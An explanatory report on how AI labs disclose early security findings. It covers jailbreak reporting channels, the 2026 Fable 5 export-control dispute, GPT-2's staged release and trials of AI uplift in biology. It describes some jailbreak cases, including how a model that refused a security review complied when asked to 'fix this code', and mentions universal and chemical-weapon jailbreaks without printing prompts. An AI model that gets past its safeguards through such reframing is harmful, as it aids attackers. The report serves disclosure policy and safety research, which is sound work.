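# How AI Labs Should Communicate Early Security Findings About Their Models

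## What early security findings are and who needs to hear about them

AI labs, the companies that build large models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often learn about security problems gradually, by testing models before release, watching customers' accounts for signs of abuse and receiving reports from outside researchers. An early security finding is a result that a lab announces before anyone has fully investigated it, checked it independently or fixed the problem. For example, a test may show that a model can write working attack code when no one has yet run the same test on older models. Or a lab may see that a customer used its model to probe a company's network, but not know whether the customer got in.

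The lab can then disclose the finding at once, on thin evidence, or wait until it knows more, leaving people who may be in danger uninformed. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous information, points out that a lab can publish later what it has held back but cannot take back what it has published. This favours waiting only where delay does little harm. If an attack is under way, the harm from delay is also hard to reverse, since nobody can recall stolen data. The paper adds that a lab can tell some people before others, and release some details while keeping the rest back.

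### Four kinds of finding

The evidence that a lab can show in the first days depends a good deal on what sort of thing it has found.

A misuse report describes how people used a lab's model for harm, such as hacking or fraud. The evidence is the lab's own record of what those users typed, what the model produced, and when. That record can be detailed from the first day, but it covers only what happened on the lab's service. The lab usually needs help from victims, security firms or the police to learn whether the malicious code ran, what the attackers took and who they were.

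A capability finding is a test result showing what a model could do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The lab controls the experiment and can repeat it, but early on it often lacks a comparison. The practical meaning of the result depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Measuring uplift takes longer than running the first test. A test of the model alone can also mislead. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers concentrate on the model and overlook how it behaves inside a larger product with real users.

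An incident is an event in which a model or its user affected a real system without authorization. The harm has already happened, but the evidence is usually split between the logs of at least two organizations, the lab and the system's owner. Until they compare records, any estimate of the incident's scale is provisional.

The last kind of finding is a flaw in the model itself or in its safeguards. The most familiar example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. The person who found it can give the lab the prompt to try within minutes, so the lab can often confirm the flaw easily. Its seriousness is harder to judge, because a working jailbreak may unlock something dangerous or something anyone could find with a search engine.

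### Coordinated disclosure

For flaws in ordinary software, security researchers and vendors have a settled routine, coordinated disclosure: they first tell those who can fix a flaw, and publish details after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* is one of the standard descriptions. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered such disclosures since 1988. Following the stages in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, with the deadline added, the routine runs like this:

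1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor of the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
2. The vendor triages the report. It checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against the other reports waiting for attention.
3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, usually a software patch, and the finder confirms that it works.
4. A deadline runs in the meantime. The finder stays silent for a limited period, traditionally a few months, though the affected parties can still hear of the flaw in private.
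5. The vendor, the finder and any coordinator publish the flaw together with the fix, and users install it.

The order of disclosure follows from who can act on the information. CERT/CC notes that knowledge of a flaw helps attackers if the people running the software cannot protect themselves. This is why bounty programmes, according to the industry body BSA, typically forbid researchers to publish before the vendor has released a fix. The deadline is there in case the vendor never acts on the report.

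### Where jailbreaks do not fit

The first difficult step is triage. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it and its sister model, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

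Earlier in the dispute, Anthropic had complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) excerpted, she said that Fable had refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code". She considered this ordinary defensive work and said that Anthropic was not paying her. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. All of this comes from Anthropic or a reader it chose, so it does not settle how much reason the government had to worry. But neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is, comparable to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software.

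Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers four factors: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. If the technique adds nothing beyond existing tools, the whole score is zero. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have counted as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A capability finding therefore needs a date and a list of the alternatives available on that date.

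Flaws in a model can also be difficult to fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are often harder to locate precisely than those in ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. A lab can retrain the model or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic added a new classifier for Fable. It reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests from programmers. The company concedes that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible.

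Google has said that one reason it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that fixes require long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable case partly supports both positions, since Anthropic blocked one technique in under three weeks but still expects others to turn up. When a lab announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, readers need to know which technique it means, how often the fix works and who tested it. It is also harder to tell when to publish "after the fix", because variations of a published technique may still work.

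One vendor, or a known group of vendors, can usually repair a software bug, but a jailbreak may work on the models of several competing labs. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, classes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful requests, as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. If the finder tells only one lab, the others stay exposed. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

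### What vendors accept, and what outside researchers meet

Many AI companies do not treat a jailbreak as a reportable flaw at all. The best evidence comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the USENIX Security conference of 2026. The researchers took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each vendor's rules on reporting security flaws. For 96 of them they found no reporting channel. They read the policies of the other 168 and found that only 48 mentioned AI flaws explicitly. For those 48 they recorded which kinds of flaw the vendors accept and which they exclude. Some of the counts are:

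| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

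Vendors accept reports of problems that already counted as security flaws before AI, such as one customer reading another's data, and they protect their own intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept reports about what a model can be prompted to produce. OpenAI wrote that such issues cannot "be fixed directly", Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and Meta excluded results that nobody can reproduce consistently. These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty, but weaker grounds for having nowhere to send the report. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, offer a separate unpaid channel.

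Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that clarify how to report AI flaws, 115 that do not mention them, and 103 that either have no reporting channel or refuse AI reports. They acknowledge that vendors in the second group may still accept AI reports. For example, the developer of the coding tool Cursor has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code, although its policy does not mention AI. The study covers only published rules, so it cannot show how vendors handle the reports they get, and its data end in August 2025.

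Writing a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for researchers to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both labs require the researcher to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit to grading against a rubric that the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. It is unclear whether someone who has signed may warn a second lab about the same technique. Outside those programmes, researchers may get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

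Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and stand to benefit from better terms, but they quote the companies' own contract language. They also credit Anthropic with an exception, a channel it opened after the Fable dispute for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of that model. The channel pays nothing, but it requires no such agreement, allows publication once the timing has been coordinated, and leaves researchers free to tell other vendors.

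Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *FLARE-AI*, for the part of this problem that better reporting systems can solve. They define "flaw" broadly as any condition that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and found that researchers often did not know that the channels existed or what each one covered. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and often left out details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. Recipients seldom passed reports on, and few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

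FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. It opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question directs the user to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two determine which further questions appear, up to 30 in all, of which six are required. The tool then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format and keeps no central copy. The user can download the report or send it to any combination of developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

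Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they do not offer it as a way to comply with legal reporting duties. Because a form cannot oblige a lab to answer, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks by a common rubric, notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies together, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. Someone would have to fund the triage. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed bounty programmes for jailbreaks but warned that triage can be a considerable burden. The two bodies left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be deployed.

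### The audiences

Coordinated disclosure has few recipients because its purpose is to get a patch made and installed. An early finding about a model can concern more people, and they need different things.

Affected parties are the people and organizations whose systems or data the finding concerns. The lab needs to tell them quickly and privately what it saw, on which system and when, even if it cannot yet explain what happened. They may also have evidence the lab lacks, so telling them early can improve the finding.

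Defenders are security staff at other organizations, who may have been attacked without noticing. A general warning gives them little to act on. To check whether they were attacked, they need indicators of compromise (technical traces such as addresses or file hashes) or a description of the method precise enough to search for.

Other labs need to know the technique and what has worked against it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues for developers disclosing risks and remedies to one another, and mentions a pilot with other labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. Outsiders can't easily tell how much information labs share in these ways, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors.

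Regulators and other government bodies need a judgement of severity that they can compare across companies, the evidence behind it, and a statement of how sure the lab is. The law sometimes sets a deadline for telling them. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them.

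The public, which here includes customers and journalists, needs to know what happened, how the result compares with what was already possible, what remains unknown and whether to do anything. It has no use for the working prompt. Most readers cannot test a claim themselves, so they also need to know whether anyone outside the lab has tested it.

A sensible default is to tell affected parties first and the public last, but this fails when the finding is already public or about to be. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether whoever reports a flaw has gone public or soon will, yet only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about this.

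### Two errors, and the hazard of attention

A lab that speaks early risks threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Defenders then spend time on the wrong problem and may discount the next warning, and governments may act on a mistaken picture. If Anthropic's retests are right, the Fable suspension took a model away from customers for nearly three weeks over a technique that gave attackers nothing new, which shows the harm an overrated finding can do, no matter who overrates it.

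Understatement is the opposite error. It presents a danger as smaller, more remote or better contained than the evidence supports, or omits it. Victims then do not check their systems, and other labs leave the same vulnerability unfixed. Labs have motives to understate. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. One announcement can contain both errors if a lab exaggerates what its model can do and understates its own failure to contain it. An early claim that later proves wrong is neither error if the lab stated its confidence honestly.

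Even an accurate announcement can do harm, because publicity can point malicious people to a promising method or target. This risk is called attention hazard. From a headline saying that models are good at finding flaws in a certain type of equipment, an attacker can learn where to look, even if no code is published. Anthropic's draft severity scale partly accounts for this risk. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the full score, so publication can raise the severity of an unchanged flaw. The hazard is greatest when defenders cannot yet act on the news, as with a jailbreak that has no fix. It almost disappears once attackers know the method, and after that, withholding the news mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

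Headlines seldom contain the details needed to judge whether a lab struck the balance well, but the same questions can bring them out in every case. What exactly did the lab claim, and which of the four kinds of finding was it? What evidence did the lab have, and what did it compare the result with? Whom did it tell, privately and publicly, and on what dates? Who outside the lab had the access needed to check? What did the lab later correct? Revisions are normal for early findings, and an account that never changes may mean that the lab was right the first time or that nobody looked again.

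## GPT-2: a model held back because it might be misused

The first early finding to cause a public quarrel over disclosure concerned a model's ability to write rather than to hack. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. By repeating that prediction, it could continue any passage a user gave it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 8 million web pages.

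OpenAI feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the weights (the trained parameters needed to run the model), the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research group citing safety as a reason to keep AI work secret.

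This was a capability finding, supported by benchmark scores and sample texts. OpenAI said it had hand-picked the samples. It estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and did poorly on technical ones, and it mentioned oddities such as fires burning under water. The announcement included no measurement of how many readers would believe the text or how much the model would help a propagandist.

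### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines said

OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The announcement did not call the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today." It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

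The next day Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported in the *Independent* that OpenAI considered the software too dangerous to make public, but none of the OpenAI statements he quoted contains those words. *Wired* had a similar headline, which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* identified at the time as the magazine's own interpretation. The phrase was still in use in November, when The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that the full model was out.

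The phrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of harm. But it presents a worry about what people might do with large language models as a judgment on one program, and it leaves out OpenAI's doubts. OpenAI's staff also gave reporters frightening material. David Luan, its vice president of engineering, told *Wired* that someone with malicious intent might generate "high quality fake news" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2019). Its policy director compared the technology to the face-swapping software behind deepfakes.

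### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI went on to publish GPT-2 in four sizes, each with material to help others study it:

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
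| August | 774 million | Technical report, and a template agreement for sharing models between organizations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for the model's text, and a model card describing its biases |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

A staged release is meant to let people examine each model and watch its effects before the next one appears. OpenAI did not present this as its plan until May. In February it had promised a discussion but gave no schedule for releasing anything more. When it released the second size of the model, it said it had considered how easily people could generate coherent text with it, what misuse it had seen, and how soon others would build something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model of that size.

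Starting in May, OpenAI also gave the larger versions to selected partners. In August it named four: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The partners studied how much readers trust the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it has and how well software can detect its output. This was the first organized outside examination of the full model, but it was not wholly independent, because the partners' terms let OpenAI review their results before publication. Those terms appear in OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), published in August and updated in November.

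### What the evidence showed

OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to judge news articles, and in one group 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In a later survey, people rated the credibility of text from different sizes of the model out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

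OpenAI said that the August result made it more cautious about releasing language models, and that the November result made it more willing. It reasoned that the full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public, so releasing it would add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but a lab that makes each release only slightly more capable than the last can use it every time without ever having to justify the total added risk.

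The results on detection were less encouraging. OpenAI trained a classifier that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a website screens a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, with a detector that is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It will correctly flag 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so most of the flagged posts will be human-written. Text from larger models was also harder to detect, and further training on a special set of texts made it harder still.

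Researchers at Middlebury used fine-tuning, or further training, to adapt GPT-2 to four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each, which confirmed that misuse was possible but didn't show that anyone was attempting it.

OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill and the discussion had declined by May. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning created a mild attention hazard by prompting people to discuss misuse. In November OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Anyone could download the smaller versions and run them privately,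 so OpenAI had none of the customer records that labs now base their misuse reports on.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

VentureBeat pointed out that without the full model, other researchers could not fully verify OpenAI's February claims or replicate the results. But OpenAI had given journalists access to it. The digital-rights group EFF objected that reporters could use the model before publication, while most researchers could not use it even afterwards. Academics complained that this put them at a disadvantage, according to an article from *The Verge* that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reprinted. In the same article, Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that releasing the model would be "irreversible". Wasil and colleagues later made the same point about disclosure in general.

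Many critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that most academics in the field had reacted negatively. He listed their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate media hype. Others told Axios that OpenAI was holding back an important advance. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because if GPT-2 was nothing special, researchers lost little by not having it.

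The charge about motive is harder to settle. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe of McGill University set out the theory that OpenAI had withheld the model because newspapers like stories about dangerous AI, and noted that it had clearly invited coverage by giving journalists access. That access is evidence that OpenAI wanted attention, but it doesn't show much about whether OpenAI believed its own warning, because a lab that sincerely wanted the public to know about a risk would also invite coverage.

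EFF's other objection was to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where it is an older name for coordinated disclosure. Coordinated disclosure relies on a vendor who can fix the flaw, and no vendor could fix the problem of convincing fake text. The vulnerable party was society as a whole, which could adapt only if it knew what was coming. EFF also complained that OpenAI had set no date for a full release, which was true in February.

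OpenAI's main defence was that it was testing a norm before anyone urgently needed one. It said that biologists and security researchers had long argued about when to publish dangerous work, and that AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision on similar grounds, though the magazine also published the opposing case. By August the experiment had won some respect. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it had been "useful".

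There are good reasons to practise on a model that will probably do little harm, but a practice run and a warning call for different announcements. OpenAI admitted that it was unsure of its decision, but it did not say how likely it thought this model was to cause serious harm. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI was doing a practice run or responding to an emergency, and the press reported an emergency.

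### Students rebuild the model

OpenAI had withheld the finished model but outlined how to make one. GPT-2 was a larger version of a design that OpenAI had already published. A footnote to the announcement described how to assemble similar training data by collecting the web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three points of approval. Anyone trying to reproduce the model then needed only to write the code and find enough computing power.

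In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and would release it, but he decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some organizations followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their own text generator, Grover, and the AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible, and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

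Within days, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently completed master's degrees at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online for anyone to download. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination among those able to build the same system. That coordination held for six months, until Gokaslan and Cohen chose not to wait. Withholding a model that others can replicate can still delay its spread, but the length of the delay depends on the capable group least willing to cooperate.

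### The forecast, the decision and the wording

OpenAI predicted that language models would make deceptive text cheaper to produce. Nine months of looking turned up no confirmed harm from GPT-2 itself. There was more support for the broader prediction by 2024, when OpenAI was reporting that covert influence campaigns had used its newer models to write posts and comments. But the original warning gave no date or probability, so it is hard to count this as a successful forecast.

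The decision to withhold the model was defensible in February, when OpenAI knew little about the risk and could reverse its choice later with only modest harm to researchers. It is doubtful that the decision prevented any misuse. The absence of misuse could mean that withholding the model worked, but it seems more likely that the threat was small, because an equally large model was freely available from August and OpenAI had still seen no clear misuse by November. After August, withholding the original protected almost nobody. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give others an example of a complete staged release, which is a research reason rather than a safety reason.

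OpenAI worded the announcement more carefully than its reputation suggests. It stated its doubts, admitted that it had selected the samples and conceded that others could copy the model. Its worst mistake was announcing the model in February before its university partners had tested the full version. With earlier testing, the announcement could have included their measurements, and reporters would have had someone other than OpenAI to ask. The "responsible disclosure" label also wrongly implied that there was a fix and a publication date.

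### What later labs took from it

Later cases exposed weaknesses in staged release, which protects people only while the lab can keep the next stage secure. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them 12 days later.

For GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, OpenAI instead kept the weights and let customers use the model through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse and cut off offenders. Labs also continued to give selected partners early access, as Anthropic did with its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI published a short model card with the full GPT-2, an early example of the documentation that labs now expand into system cards, which report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

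Outside testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that testers would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

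## Biological misuse trials: reporting small and uncertain effects

OpenAI had not measured how much GPT-2 would help propagandists when it withheld the model in 2019, but five years later it tried to measure whether GPT-4 made it easier to find information about creating biological threats. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that people with the model did slightly better than people without it, though the difference might have been due to chance. A lab can easily word such a result in a way that frightens readers or reassures them without good grounds.

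### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. In sessions of up to five hours, everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Biosecurity specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

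Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy, out of 10, than experts without it. The gain for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A study that runs many tests at that standard is likely to get some false alarms. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so with ten tests the limit for each is 0.5%. None of the differences met this stricter limit. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

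OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive. Others left out this uncertainty and made claims the data didn't support. Semafor reported that GPT-4 made it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, while a post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistics. He said the study was designed to test only whether the model made people more accurate, so it needed one test and no correction for multiple comparisons. He added that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, that 25 people per group was very few, and that a result for GPT-4 gave no information about GPT-5. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI treated as worrying, compared with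 one of the 25 without it.

Marcus was largely right about the correction. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, and the Bonferroni correction makes a miss more likely. But accuracy was one of five measures OpenAI had listed, and critics could also have objected if OpenAI had singled it out afterwards because its result was clear. Marcus's own figures need caution too. If the model made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to score that highly anyway, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group by chance about one time in six. He also likened the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain stronger biologists would tend to lead on every one.

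The worst part of OpenAI's wording was "at most", which implies an upper limit that the averages in its summary could not support. To state a limit, OpenAI needed to give the largest gain consistent with its data, and it acknowledged elsewhere that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It could have written that experts with GPT-4 scored about 0.9 points higher, but that the study was too small to show whether this was due to chance or whether the true gain was larger.

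Even a firm result would have covered only part of the problem. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the conclusions of both this study and a similar one from the RAND Corporation might be overstated, and noted that RAND tested only whether people could produce a plan. OpenAI conceded that information alone is not enough to make a biological weapon.

### A trial in a laboratory

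*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether people could do the physical laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease. Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

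The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Registering its main measure in advance would have spared OpenAI much of its argument with Marcus.

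In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet.

### Working through the numbers

The percentages look more solid than the counts behind them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The groups had 77 and 76 members, which adds up to the full 153. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not finishing.
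2. 5.2% of 77 is four people, and 6.6% of 76 is five people.
3. The difference, models minus internet, is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points.
4. Each group's rate has its own margin of error. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives a 95% range of 2.0% to 12.6% for the group with models and 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group.
5. Newcombe's method combines the two ranges. The lower limit is −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9, where 3.2 is the distance from 5.2 down to 2.0 and 7.9 the distance from 6.6 up to 14.5. The upper limit is −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9, from the distances on the other sides.

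The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher for the group with models, which matches the interval that Hong and colleagues report. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of 6.6 points, which would double the internet group's rate. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have been ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%.

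A result of "no significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect. To support the stronger claim of "no uplift", that there is no effect, a trial must be able to detect an effect worth worrying about, which this trial mostly could not do. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Using the formula they used for planning, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people in each group.

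The trial still ruled out a gap as large as experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish, and that 15-point gap is well outside the trial's interval for the difference. But the trial did not rule out their forecast in relative terms. They had predicted a rate 2.25 times as high with models, and the trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The two scales give different results because hardly anyone finished in either group. A lab that says its trial "ruled out a large effect" should say whether it means a large number of extra successes or a large multiple of a small number.

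### The estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. The internet group did better only in assembling DNA, where 18% succeeded, compared with 16% of the group with models.

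From these results, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. In the same analysis, they put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, while the raw counts give 0.79. The estimates differ because the analysis uses results from the individual tasks, where many more people succeeded.

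This is useful evidence, but weaker than the registered comparison. The researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when the main result had proved uninformative, and the interval still includes no effect and some harm. Their result for growing cells needs similar care. Among people who attended nearly every session, the advantage was significant at P = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 2.5% of the time. The researchers did not correct for testing four separate tasks because they considered each a distinct skill. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and the result would not have been significant.

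### Three headlines from one trial

An inflated headline would be "AI makes beginners 40% better at building viruses". The 40% comes from the real estimate of 1.4, but the headline leaves out the interval and describes a typical laboratory task as building a complete virus. It also implies that the viruses are dangerous, though nobody in the trial made a dangerous virus.

The headline "AI gives amateurs no help in making viruses, trial finds" is falsely reassuring because it presents a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none. A press officer could still defend it by pointing to the main result, and could even add that the internet group did better.

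An accurate version is "Few novices finished virus-lab tasks with or without 2025 AI, and a doubling remains possible". It is duller, and it gives the reader the low success rate, the date of the models and the uncertainty. A lab could follow it with a paragraph like this:

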